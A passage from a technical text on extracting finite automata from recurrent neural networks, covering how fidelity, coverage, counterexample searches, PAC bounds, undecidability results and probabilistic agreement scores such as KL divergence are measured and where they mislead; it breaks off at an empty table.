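A fidelity score can also look high because it leaves out strings. Weiss and colleagues ran Omlin and Giles's extraction on their networks, splitting each hidden unit's range into two intervals. Even the smallest networks then had 2⁵⁰ possible regions, and the extraction often did not finish within 1,000 seconds. The unfinished automata often had more than 60,000 states but lacked many transitions, so they could not read every string to the end.

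*Coverage* is the share of test strings that an automaton can read to the end. On the strings they covered, the automata often agreed with their networks more than 99% of the time, but their coverage of strings of length 1,000 fell towards zero. If a missing answer counts as a disagreement, then:

fidelity on all strings = coverage × fidelity on covered strings

In a second experiment, Weiss and colleagues stopped the extraction after 50 seconds. The table shows their averages for three GRUs trained on five-state languages. The last column is the product of the two averages, so it is approximate.

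| String length | Coverage | Fidelity on covered strings | Fidelity on all strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 90.5% | 46% |
| 15 | 25.3% | 92.0% | 23% |
| 50 | 2.7% | 96.3% | 3% |

As string length increases from 10 to 50, fidelity on covered strings rises, but the automata become almost useless. Fidelity probably rises partly because an incomplete automaton can process a long string only if the string stays in regions already explored, such as a stable region for rejected strings, where agreement is easy. Weiss and colleagues also suggest that the partition may have been fine enough for the automaton to memorise the strings it was built from.

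Some extraction methods also limit coverage on purpose. Da Silva and Yovine compared the older bracket-language method, which never queries the network on badly bracketed strings, with a version that does. For all 18 networks and artificial targets they tested, the two extracted grammars agreed on every well-bracketed string in the sample. But for one transformer, the new version's underlying automaton had 53 states, while the old version's had 2. The extra states describe how the transformer treats badly bracketed strings.

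Da Silva and Yovine also record any badly bracketed string that the network accepts. A single such string proves the network has not learned a proper bracket language. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the learner tests only the strings that come up during its run.

### Comparing search strategies

The search used by Weiss and colleagues can miss disagreements that other methods find. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues presented a model-guided search, which uses the proposed automaton to design its tests. Each test takes the automaton to one of its known states and then explores from there. Unlike the partition-based search, it is black-box.

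Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, ran L* with three different searches on networks trained on the Tomita grammars. All the networks were 100% accurate on their training and validation data, and each extraction had a 500-second time limit. The table gives the number of states in the final automata.

| Grammar | Smallest DFA for the grammar | Partition-based search | Random sampling | Model-guided search |
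|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

L* always proposes the smallest DFA consistent with the labels it has seen, so the 46-state DFA for grammar 1 proves that the network did not learn the two-state language, despite its perfect scores. The model-guided search found mistakes in every network except the one for grammar 4.

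Muškardin writes that most of the automata from the partition-based search matched the training grammars, but under the usual definitions, the sizes for grammars 5 and 7 are wrong. The two-state result for grammar 7 may be another case of the search stopping too early.

Muškardin also uses size as a measure of accuracy and concludes that the model-guided automata are closest to their networks. Size alone doesn't justify this conclusion. L* built a 134-state automaton for Weiss and colleagues' e-mail network, but its agreement with the network on the training set was close to random. More states mean that the search found more disagreements, but an automaton that fits every counterexample found so far can still generalise badly. Measuring fidelity on a common test set would strengthen the comparison.

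A second experiment avoids this problem. Muškardin let the other two searches finish on networks trained on balanced parentheses, then used the model-guided search to look for errors in the resulting automata. The partition-based search had stopped after finding two counterexamples, and the model-guided search found six more, each in under five seconds. Random sampling had also stopped after two, the second of which took 2,163 tests to find. The model-guided search then found further counterexamples after an average of 166 tests.

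A variant that prioritizes symbols leading to a different automaton state needed only about seven tests on average. It suits this language because only parentheses, not letters, can change the state. *Learning Tree Automata with Term Rewriting* (2026) found a similar benefit from prior knowledge in a study without neural networks. With approximate equivalence queries, the learned automata were 91.3% accurate, and specifying that an operation was associative raised this to 96.7%.

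The difference between the searches was largest once L* had learned the correct grammar and only the network's own mistakes remained. In one experiment on grammar 3, random sampling needed 33,929 tests to find a mistake, while the model-guided search needed 1,428. The random sampling result suggests that the five-state automaton agreed with the network on roughly 99.997% of the sampled strings. The model-guided search then found each later counterexample within 124 tests, because the larger automaton gave it more states to explore from. Muškardin shows one representative run per experiment, so it is unclear how much these numbers vary.

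These results raise doubts about perfect scores from methods that do not search for counterexamples, such as the 100% fidelities that Slimi and colleagues reported on the Tomita grammars. Muškardin used different networks, so the results do not contradict each other. A model-guided search on Slimi and colleagues' networks could show whether the extracted automata are exact or the test strings missed disagreements.

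### When the automaton keeps growing

A better search does not necessarily produce a more useful automaton. When a network has generalised badly, L* adds states to account for each mistake and can soon run out of time. Weiss and colleagues mention DFAs with more than 30,000 states. They set time or size limits and return L*'s last proposal, which often still has high fidelity. For three GRUs trained on ten-state languages, extraction reached the 30-second limit each time and gave automata with 11, 11 and 155 states. Average fidelity was about 99.9%, so the score did not reflect the difference in size.

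The learning algorithm affects how easily one can stop early. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compared L* with KV, an alternative that needs n rounds to learn a DFA with n states. L* takes fewer rounds and depends less on the search for counterexamples, but KV's automaton grows slowly, which makes it easier to stop at a chosen size.

They used both algorithms in a 2023 competition to extract simple models from trained networks. For one network, a 200-state automaton had an error rate of 0.12% on the organisers' hidden test set, and a 7,708-state automaton reduced this only to 0.075%. For another network, an 18-state automaton had an error rate of 0.0002%, but Muškardin reports that a stronger search found many counterexamples to it.

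Some researchers stop at a chosen level of agreement instead. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) used this rule for a learner whose teacher was a known language, not a network. The learner compares each proposed automaton with the language on 738 new strings of at most ten symbols and stops when agreement reaches 95%, so it can finish with up to 36 known disagreements. On strings of length 6, the automaton that rejects every parenthesis would easily reach 95% agreement.

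## What does an agreement rate on sampled strings certify?

The learner that stopped at 95% agreement compared each proposed automaton with its target on 738 strings, the number a standard statistical bound gives for estimating an agreement rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. A test on sampled strings can support the claim, at a chosen confidence level, that the automaton and the network disagree on less than a certain share of new strings from the same distribution. The claim holds only if the tester fixes both the automaton and the network before drawing the strings, and draws the strings independently.

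### How many strings does a bound require?

Let p be the probability that the automaton and the network disagree on a random string from the test distribution. The probability that they agree on all of n independent strings is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is ε or more, this is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting (1 − ε)ⁿ equal to δ, the risk of error one is willing to accept, gives:

ε = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For 1,000 agreeing strings and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.003, so one can claim with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 0.3%. At this confidence level, the bound is approximately 3/n for n agreeing strings, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 strings with no disagreements.

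The 95% means that an automaton that disagrees with the network on 0.3% of strings or more has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that an automaton that passed disagrees less often than that, which also depends on which automata were tested. If all of them disagreed on 0.3% of strings or more, every pass would be a mistake.

TREPAN's leaf test uses the same reasoning. Craven's formula requires 52 instances of one class before TREPAN declares a leaf at least 95% pure, but the formula relies on an approximation, and the exact calculation gives 59.

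When some strings disagree, one can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its expected value. If p̂ is the measured disagreement rate and t the margin of error, then:

probability that |p̂ − p| ≥ t is at most 2 exp(−2nt²)

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 strings. Halving the margin takes four times as many. With 1,000 strings, the margin is 4.3 points.

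Hoeffding's inequality holds for every disagreement rate p, so its bound is loose when fidelity is high. Measured rates vary most from sample to sample when p is near one half, and much less when p is near zero. For 10 disagreements in 1,000 strings, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 94.7% on the true fidelity. An exact binomial calculation gives a range of 98.2% to 99.5%.

### Sampling in place of an equivalence query

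L* must check each proposed automaton against the network. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, suggested random sampling as a practical substitute for an exact check. The learner draws strings and compares the automaton's labels with the network's. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample, and if there is none, the learner stops.

A learner that makes many proposals gives bad automata many chances to pass by luck. Angluin therefore increases the sample with each query. The i-th query uses this many strings, rounded up:

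rᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query needs 369 strings, and each later query needs about 69 more than the one before. The tenth needs 100 × (2.996 + 6.931), or 993 strings.

An automaton that disagrees with the network on more than ε of strings passes the i-th test with probability at most δ/2ⁱ. The bounds δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on sum to δ, so the total risk of stopping at a bad automaton stays below δ however many proposals the learner makes. Such a result is called *probably approximately correct* (PAC), where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

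An approximately correct automaton can still describe its target poorly. Suppose the target language contains a single binary string of length 20. Identifying it exactly can take over a million queries, but the learner in Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* needs only about 3,400 random draws for a PAC guarantee with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. If the target string is never drawn, the learner may name any string it has not yet seen. When all strings of length 20 are equally likely, it will name the wrong string more than 99% of the time. The guarantee still holds because the answer is wrong on only two of the 1,048,576 strings. Likewise, the depth-1 automaton for balanced parentheses would pass a test on 993 random strings of length 6 about 98% of the time.

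### Reused strings, dependent strings and missing lengths

Suppose a researcher extracts 100 automata with different settings, tests them all on the same 1,000 strings, and reports the best. Each disagrees with the network on 0.5% of strings. Each has only a 0.7% chance of a perfect score, but if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 49%. If one does, claiming that its disagreement rate is below 0.3% would be wrong.

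The simplest remedy is to test the chosen automaton on new strings. Another is to account for the number of candidates m, which raises the bound to about (ln m + ln(1/δ))/n. For 100 candidates and 1,000 strings, the bound is 0.8%.

This correction can also cover strings that the researcher used to build the automaton, if the strings were drawn at random and the automaton is small. There are 5¹⁰ × 2⁵, or 312.5 million, ways to define a five-state DFA over two symbols with a fixed starting state. Counting all of them as candidates gives a bound of 2.2% for any automaton of up to five states that agrees with the network on 1,000 random strings, no matter how the researcher found it. For 50 states, the same calculation gives 35%. An automaton's size therefore affects how much its agreement score proves, as well as how easy the automaton is to read.

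Including the network's training strings in the sample causes a similar problem. In one experiment by Weiss and colleagues, an automaton and a network agreed on 22,000 strings, but 20,000 of these were the network's training strings. Training had adjusted the network to label them correctly, so they are not a fair sample of its behaviour on new strings. The 2,000 test strings alone limit the disagreement rate to 0.15%, whereas counting all 22,000 would give a limit of 0.014%.

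Comparisons within a string can also depend on one another. If a tester draws 50 strings of 20 symbols and compares the labels after every symbol, the test makes 1,000 comparisons but has only 50 independent draws. Once both machines reach a stable rejecting state, all later comparisons in that string will agree. The safe approach is to count each string as one draw. Fifty strings with no disagreement then show, with 95% confidence, that at most 5.8% of such strings contain a disagreement.

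A certificate also does not extend to lengths that the test distribution never produces, and it depends on how heavily the distribution weights the lengths it does produce. To select networks for extraction, Weiss and colleagues measured accuracy on up to 1,000 random strings at each of the lengths 1, 4, 7, and so on up to 28. For a binary alphabet, that makes about 7,100 strings, of which 30% have 13 symbols or fewer. In a uniform sample of all binary strings of up to 28 symbols, only 0.003% would be that short. An automaton that disagreed with its network on every string of up to 13 symbols and agreed on all others would have a fidelity of 70% on the first set and about 99.997% on the second.

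Ending each string with a fixed probability after each symbol allows samples of every length. But if that probability is 1/20, only about one string in 28,500 reaches 200 symbols. Disagreement on every string of at least that length would hardly change the score, although some networks that label short strings perfectly fail on almost all strings of 200 symbols. Marzouk observes that the field has no shared experimental framework or agreed measures for comparing extraction methods. Two papers may therefore report the same fidelity for very different sets of strings.

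### Unequal classes

If a network accepts 1% of the test strings, an automaton that rejects everything has a fidelity of 99%. The statistical bound still holds, but the automaton contains no information about which strings the network accepts. The table compares this automaton with two others on 10,000 strings, 100 of which the network accepts.

| Automaton | Fidelity | Agreement on strings the network accepts | Agreement on strings the network rejects | Kappa |
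|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 99% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Accepts 50 of the 100, and 50 others | 99% | 50% | 99.5% | 0.49 |
| Accepts all 100, and 100 others | 99% | 100% | 99.0% | 0.66 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If F is the fidelity, and a and b are the shares of strings that the network and the automaton accept, then:

E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

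κ = (F − E) / (1 − E)

E is the agreement expected if the automaton accepted strings at random while keeping the same acceptance rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It equals Burger's skill score with this random labeller as the reference model. A random labeller is a much weaker reference than a model trained separately on the same task, so a high kappa does not show that the automaton copied the network.

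The per-class rates also show the direction of the errors. The second automaton rejects half of the strings that the network accepts, while the third accepts all of them but also accepts strings that the network rejects. This difference matters if the network screens for something dangerous and a missed case is worse than a false alarm.

Neither kappa nor the class rates detect a failure that affects only a small part of a class. On parentheses strings of length 6, the automaton that rejects every string containing a parenthesis has a kappa of 0.97 and class rates of 98% and 100%. To find its error, one has to score the balanced strings that contain parentheses as a separate group.

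Per-class rates also need enough strings in each class. If the network accepts 1% of strings, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten accepted ones. Perfect agreement on ten strings shows only that disagreement within that class is below 26%. Lowering that bound to 0.3% takes perfect agreement on 1,000 accepted strings, which means labelling about 100,000 random strings or finding a way to generate accepted ones directly.

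### Extraction with a PAC guarantee

*Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) proposes a way to extract automata that are approximately correct with respect to a network. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) extends this work and tests it on LSTMs. The algorithm, Bounded-L*, is a black-box method that runs L* with the network as the teacher and uses Angluin's sampling test for equivalence queries.

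L* might never stop on a network, because there may be no DFA that matches the network exactly. Bounded-L* therefore limits the number of states and the length of its membership queries. When a run exceeds either limit, the algorithm returns its last proposed automaton.

What the guarantee covers depends on how the run ends. If the automaton passes the sampling test, Angluin's guarantee applies. If the run ends at a limit, the returned automaton has failed its test, with k disagreements among r strings. Mayr derives a weaker bound for this case:

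ε* = (ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (r − k)

Here C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of r. The bound is safe but loose. With ε = δ = 0.05, the tenth query uses 199 strings. If the network and the automaton disagree on five of them, the measured disagreement rate is 2.5% and ε* is 12.7%, while an exact binomial calculation gives a 95% upper limit of 5.2%.

Mayr ran five experiments, the last four with ε = δ = 0.05. The networks' errors are measured against the ground truth.

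| Task | Network's error | Limits | Automata extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a's and b's that are empty or end in a | 0% | not reached | the correct one in all 100 runs |
| A language from earlier work by Omlin and Giles | 43.0% | 10 states | 6 different ones, with 11 to 13 states |
| The same language, different training data | 33.5% | queries of 12 symbols | 11 different ones, with 4 to 27 states |
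| A communication protocol | 24.7% | queries of 5 symbols | 2 different ones, with 2 and 4 states |
| Customer actions in an online shop | 0.006% | 10 states, queries of 16 symbols | 6 different ones, with 3 to 13 states |

In the second experiment, all 20 runs reached the limit, so none of the automata passed the test. Yet they disagreed with the network on less than 5% of the other random strings Mayr tried. Failing the test is weak evidence against an automaton, since one that disagrees on 2% of strings has less than a 2% chance of agreeing on 199 in a row. The network itself was wrong on 43% of strings, so these automata were faithful copies of a very inaccurate network.

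All 20 runs in the third experiment also reached the limit, but the measured disagreement was above 5% for every automaton. The measured rates across the experiments were consistent with ε*, which supports the analysis, though a loose bound is easy to satisfy.

Mayr considers the variation between runs a key concern. It comes partly from random sampling and the choice of counterexamples, and partly from the possibility that no DFA matches the network. The PAC guarantee does not prevent this variation, because two automata that each disagree with the network on 5% of strings can disagree with each other on 10%.

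The online shop network's error of 0.006% corresponds to one mistake in 16,000 test strings, but Mayr found that the network accepted a sequence in which a customer empties the shopping cart and then buys its contents. Most of the extracted automata rejected this sequence, so someone who inspected only one of these automata would have missed the flaw. A guarantee that allows 5% disagreement can leave many such cases undetected. In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca use PAC learning to check a given requirement directly.

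### Can an algorithm establish agreement on every string?

A sample cannot prove that two machines always agree. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a network and an automaton always agree, even with access to the network's weights. They compared language models, which assign each string a number instead of a yes or no, with automata that do the same.

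| Question | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two give every string the same number? | ReLU units, unlimited precision | no algorithm can always decide |
| How far apart are they, by any distance measure? | the same | no algorithm can always compute it |
| Do they agree on all strings of up to m symbols? | the same | EXP-hard |
| Does any string's probability differ by more than c? | both assign probabilities that sum to 1 | an algorithm can decide |
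| Does any string of up to m symbols differ by more than c? | the same | NP-hard |

A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. EXP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, and NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

The proof of the first result builds on Siegelmann and Sontag, who showed that a recurrent network can simulate any computer program by storing the program's memory in the digits of its hidden values. Marzouk and de la Higuera take an arbitrary program and construct a network over a one-symbol alphabet, {a}, that runs one step of the program per input symbol. One hidden unit stays at 0 until the program halts. While that unit is 0, the network assigns a string of n a's the number 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, as a certain one-state automaton does. The network and the automaton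 therefore agree on every string if and only if the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs. The second result follows because the distance between the network and the automaton is zero only when they agree on every string.

The construction also works for networks that output labels. One can make the network accept a string if the program has halted by the end of that string. The DFA that rejects every string then matches the network only if the program never halts.

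Marzouk and de la Higuera list as open the related question of whether an algorithm can decide if a DFA accepts exactly the strings whose number reaches a given cut-off. One of their own results appears to show that the answer is no for unrestricted ReLU networks. That result relies on a theorem that no algorithm can decide whether any string's number exceeds the cut-off, which amounts to deciding whether the DFA that rejects every string matches the network.

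#### How far do these results apply to real networks?

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has finitely many hidden states and the first two results do not apply to it. But a network with 100 hidden units stored as 32-bit numbers can have up to 2³²⁰⁰ hidden states, far too many to check.

The proof of EXP-hardness also uses a one-symbol alphabet, which has only m + 1 strings of up to m symbols. The result is less discouraging than it sounds because the difficulty is exponential in the number of digits needed to write m, not in m itself.

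The NP-hardness result covers LSTMs and networks with limited precision, but it does little to explain what makes networks hard to analyse. Marzouk and de la Higuera encode a logic puzzle in the automaton, which can follow many paths at once, and the network in their proof does not use its memory. A DFA follows only one path, but for DFAs and yes-or-no labels one can encode the puzzle in the network instead. The network reads a proposed solution bit by bit, tracks which conditions the solution has met, and accepts if the solution meets them all. Finding a string on which this network disagrees with a DFA that rejects everything is as hard as solving the puzzle.

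The one positive result uses a simple algorithm that lists strings one at a time and adds up their probabilities under the network and under the automaton until both totals reach 1 − c. No remaining string can then have a probability above c under either model, so no remaining difference can exceed c. The algorithm therefore never examines strings that are rare under both models, and with c = 0.001 these may be nearly all strings. It also requires knowing that the network's probabilities sum to 1. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite another result showing that no algorithm can always decide this for ReLU networks.

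### Exact claims from a limit on the number of states

*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains why no finite set of tests can prove equivalence without further assumptions. If the longest test has N symbols, a system could behave correctly for the first N symbols and incorrectly after that. The usual assumption is a limit on the system's number of states.

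The W-method turns this assumption into a finite list of test strings. In the notation of *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, the list is:

T = C · Σ^(≤k+1) · W

For each state of the automaton, C contains a string that leads to it, and W contains suffixes that distinguish every pair of states. Each test joins a string from C, a string of up to k + 1 symbols, and a suffix from W, in that order. If the network passes every such test and has at most k more states than the automaton, the two agree on all strings.

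For the four-state DFA for "no three 0s in a row", C can be {ε, 0, 00, 000} and W can be {ε, 0, 00}, where ε is the empty string. With k = 0, these sets give 19 tests, and the imperfect five-state network from the earlier examples passes all of them. The right choice for that network is k = 1, which gives 39 tests. One of them joins 000, 11 and ε into 00011, the string that exposes the network's error.

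The list roughly doubles in length each time k increases by one. For this DFA, it has at most 12 × (2^(k+2) − 1) strings, which is about 49,000 for k = 10 and 50 million for k = 20. Vaandrager and Melse consider it unrealistic to assume a small k for a black-box system, since adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its number of states.

They assume instead that every state of the system is at most k symbols away from a state reached by a string in C. The number of extra states this allows grows exponentially with k, and they prove that the W-method and several refinements remain complete under this assumption. The imperfect network meets the condition with k = 1, because its extra state is one symbol away from Dead. But if a network's hidden state drifts for a hundred symbols before causing an error, k may have to be close to a hundred, which makes the list too long to use.

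### Exact claims from a full decomposition

Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules derives the rules from the network's weights and so avoids testing. It works for feedforward networks, which process a fixed list of features in one pass, and every feature must have a finite set of possible values.

The method works because a ReLU unit either outputs 0 or passes on its input unchanged. For each unit in the first layer, the algorithm finds the combinations of feature values that make it active. For a unit in a later layer, it combines the conditions of the units that feed into it, adds up their outputs, and splits the cases again. At the output, it keeps the combinations that lead to a positive answer. Lal and Mithal demonstrate this with a small network that classifies tomatoes as ripe or not from their colour and size. The algorithm extracts two rules, "red and medium" and "red and big", which match the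 network on every possible input.

The car test problem allows only 1,728 different inputs and the income problem 108,864, so one could simply run the network on every input and calculate the exact fidelity of any extracted model, including a TREPAN tree.

Shortening the list of rules also removes the guarantee. On the nursery data, Lal and Mithal kept the 242 of 280 rules that applied to at least one training example. Fidelity was still 98.5% on the whole test set, but only 53.1% on the test cases the network got wrong.

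A recurrent network accepts strings of any length, so it has no finite list of inputs to decompose. For a fixed length, one can unroll it into a feedforward network with one layer per symbol and, if it uses ReLU units, apply the same method. The rules would then be exact up to that length, but their number could grow rapidly with length.

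## How is agreement scored when the network predicts probabilities?

Many recurrent networks predict the next symbol instead of labelling a whole string. After each symbol, the network turns its hidden state into a probability for every symbol of the alphabet and for the end of the string. Multiplying these probabilities along a string gives the string's probability, so the network is a *language model*. A DFA cannot reproduce these probabilities because its states only accept or reject. The extracted model must also output numbers, and the fidelity score must compare two probability distributions.

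### Automata that output numbers

A *probabilistic deterministic automaton* moves between states like a DFA, but each state holds a distribution over what comes next. The one below tracks whether the number of 0s so far is even or odd.

| State | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of ending | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Odd | Even |
| Odd | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Even | Odd |

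The string 010 has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.0108 when the automaton starts in Even. This automaton has two next-symbol distributions, one per state, whereas a recurrent network may have a different one for every string it reads.

A *weighted automaton* is more flexible. It can be in several states at once, with a weight for each, and the weights can be any real numbers. Marzouk and de la Higuera define the output for a string as a sum over all paths that spell it, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Take two states over the single symbol a, both with starting weight 1. Each a multiplies the first weight by 0.5 and the second by 0.2, and the final weights are 1 and −0.8. A string of n a's then gets:

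f(aⁿ) = 0.5ⁿ − 0.8 × 0.2ⁿ

The automaton assigns 0.2 to the empty string, 0.34 to a and 0.218 to aa. The values over all strings add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. With final weights of 2 and −2.4, the total would still be 1, but the empty string would get −0.4, which cannot be a probability. Extraction can produce automata that assign negative values, and some scores do not work on them.

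### Top-symbol agreement and divergence

*Top-symbol agreement* is the share of positions at which the network and the extracted model have the same most likely next symbol. It is label agreement applied to predictions. *Kullback-Leibler divergence* uses the whole distribution. If p is the network's distribution and q the extracted model's, then:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

The sum is over all possible next symbols, and the divergence is measured in nats. It is the average amount by which the extracted model's log-probability for a symbol falls below the network's, when symbols are drawn from the network's distribution. It is 0 only when the two distributions are identical.

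Stanton and colleagues report both scores for their distilled networks. The two scores can lead to opposite conclusions, as two invented cases with two symbols show. The table also includes *total variation*, which for two symbols is the absolute difference between the two distributions' probabilities for either symbol.

| Network | Extracted model | Same top symbol? | Divergence | Total variation |
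|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.99, 0.01) | yes | 1.57 nats | 0.48 |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | no | 0.0008 nats | 0.02 |

In the first case, the network produces the second symbol about half the time, but the extracted model gives it a probability of 1%. Over ten such steps in a row, the model's probability for a typical string from the network would be too low by a factor of about 6.5 million, but top-symbol agreement would still be 100%. In the second case, the two distributions are practically the same, and top-symbol agreement is 0%.

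Divergence depends on the order in which the two models are compared. Exchanging them in the first case lowers it from 1.57 to 0.62. It is also infinite if the extracted model gives zero probability to a symbol that the network can produce. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), which compares compressed language models with their originals, avoids this by setting a minimum for the compressed model's probabilities, but the score then depends on the minimum chosen. A symbol with probability 0.01 in the original and zero in the compressed model adds 0.09 nats if the minimum is 10⁻⁶ and 0.64 nats if it is 10⁻³⁰.

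Divergence has the advantage of adding up along a string. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (Mirzanejad, 2026) restates the standard rule that the divergence between two distributions over whole strings is the sum of the expected next-symbol divergences, with prefixes drawn from the first model. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) groups this sum by automaton state. Its automaton is the ground truth and the trained network is under test, so the result measures what the network learned rather than fidelity. The same grouping for an extracted automaton, with prefixes drawn from the network, would show which states account for most of the mismatch.

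### When a small divergence guarantees the same top symbol

The second case above is possible only because the network was nearly undecided. Let m be the difference between the network's highest and second-highest probabilities. Mirzanejad proves that the top symbol stays the same whenever:

D(p‖q) < m²/2

For (0.51, 0.49), m is 0.02, so the top symbols are guaranteed to match only if the divergence is below 0.0002 nats, and the divergence in the second case is larger. If the network's two highest probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, any divergence below 0.36 nats guarantees a match. The divergence can still be large when the top symbols match, as in the first case.

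*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models with the originals. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Divergence predicted this share less reliably across different texts. The share grew roughly with the square root of divergence, but the scaling factor varied fourfold between models and texts, largely because a few positions with very large divergences can dominate the average divergence.

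These copies differ from their originals by small changes that behave much like random noise. An extracted automaton differs more systematically because it assigns one distribution to many hidden states, so Felicio's ratio may not hold for it. In the first case above, total variation is 0.48 and the top symbol never changes.

### A language network reduced to its top word

*Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, an early study of language prediction by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, scored agreement using only the top symbol. Its network predicted the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar with a 30-word vocabulary. In the training sentences, male nouns such as "boy" appeared only as objects and female nouns only as subjects. The 200 sentences used for extraction reversed these roles, as in "boys that see girl like woman".

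At each step, Jacobsson and colleagues took the word represented by the network's most active output unit and replaced it with one of five classes: noun, singular verb, plural verb, "that" or end of sentence. They then applied Jacobsson's algorithm, which starts with a one-state machine and splits states until every transition and output is deterministic. The second machine in the sequence, with five states, already revealed the network's simple strategy of nearly always predicting "that" after a noun. This prediction is grammatical even where the sentence actually continues with a verb.

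The machine cannot show how strongly the network preferred "that". Its output would have been the same whether the network gave "that" a probability of 0.51 and a verb 0.49, or 0.99 and 0.01. The probabilities on the machine's arrows, such as 0.04 for one of the moves on "woman", are frequencies of moves between groups of hidden states, not the network's predictions.

Jacobsson and colleagues report that later machines followed the network more accurately but became very difficult to read. They give no agreement rate and did not report a test on further sentences, so the study illustrates what a top-word abstraction can reveal but does not measure its fidelity. They also state that the network made no errors against the ground truth, meaning that its top word was always a grammatical continuation.

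### Predicting the data better than the network does

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, kept the probabilities. Their black-box method, *spectral extraction*, works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prefixes and a set of suffixes.
2. Run the network on every prefix joined to every suffix, and put the resulting string probabilities in a table like the one L* uses.
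3. Approximate the table by one of rank r, in which every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows.
4. Calculate from this approximation the weights of an automaton with r states.

The method is based on a theorem that a weighted automaton with r states can reproduce a function on strings exactly if the function's complete, infinite table has rank r. For a trained network, the automaton usually only approximates the network's function, and a larger r tends to make the approximation closer.

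Ayache and colleagues trained networks on two real data sets and on 48 synthetic problems from a competition, each with data generated by a known probabilistic machine. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the likely strings. On the competition's test strings, they compared how well the network and the automaton each matched the true machine's probabilities. On 2,000 strings sampled from the network, they measured fidelity by comparing the automaton with the network. In both cases they divided the network's perplexity by the automaton's, so a ratio of 1 means that the automaton did as well as the network.

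Most ratios were very close to 1. Against the ground truth, the ratio was slightly above 1 for 23 of the 47 problems with published figures, so on those problems the automaton predicted the true machine better than the network did. On problem 21, the ratio was 1.05 against the ground truth but at most 0.97 against the network. As with Omlin and Giles's smallest DFAs, an extracted model can be better at the task where it differs from the network.

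Good perplexity did not ensure good next-symbol predictions. Ayache and colleagues also used a ranking score, with a maximum of 1, which measures how much of the network's probability falls on the automaton's five most probable next symbols, giving more weight to higher ranks. On problem 34, the best perplexity ratio against the ground truth was 0.999, but no automaton they tried scored above 0.574 on ranking.

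This perplexity weights each string by its probability, so rare strings hardly count, while the ranking score weights every prefix equally. The automaton with the 0.999 ratio gave 41% of the test strings a negative number instead of a probability, and Ayache and colleagues replaced these numbers with 10⁻³⁰. They argue, for a similar case, that such strings must be extremely unlikely, since otherwise the penalty would have made the perplexity much worse. They also chose the best settings using the same strings they scored on, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

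### How much agreement needs no memory?

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted L* to extract probabilistic deterministic automata. Each cell of L*'s observation table holds the probability of a string's last symbol given the symbols before it. Whole-string probabilities would work poorly because they are all close to zero for long strings, which makes them hard to tell apart.

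A network rarely repeats a distribution exactly, so the method treats two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance, usually 0.1. Unlike equality in ordinary L*, this matching is not transitive. Entries of 0.40 and 0.48 match, and so do 0.48 and 0.56, but 0.40 and 0.56 do not. The method therefore groups rows so that every pair in a group matches, and splits the groups further where needed to keep the transitions deterministic. It replaces the equivalence query with a check on up to 500 sampled strings.

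Weiss and colleagues scored the automata on 2,000 strings sampled from the network. Their "word error rate" is the share of positions where the top symbols differ, so it measures disagreement with the network, not errors on the data. The table shows this rate converted to agreement for a network trained on a synthetic language with 20 symbols. The last column applies Burger's skill formula, with the one-state automaton as the reference.

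| Extracted model | Size | Top-symbol agreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
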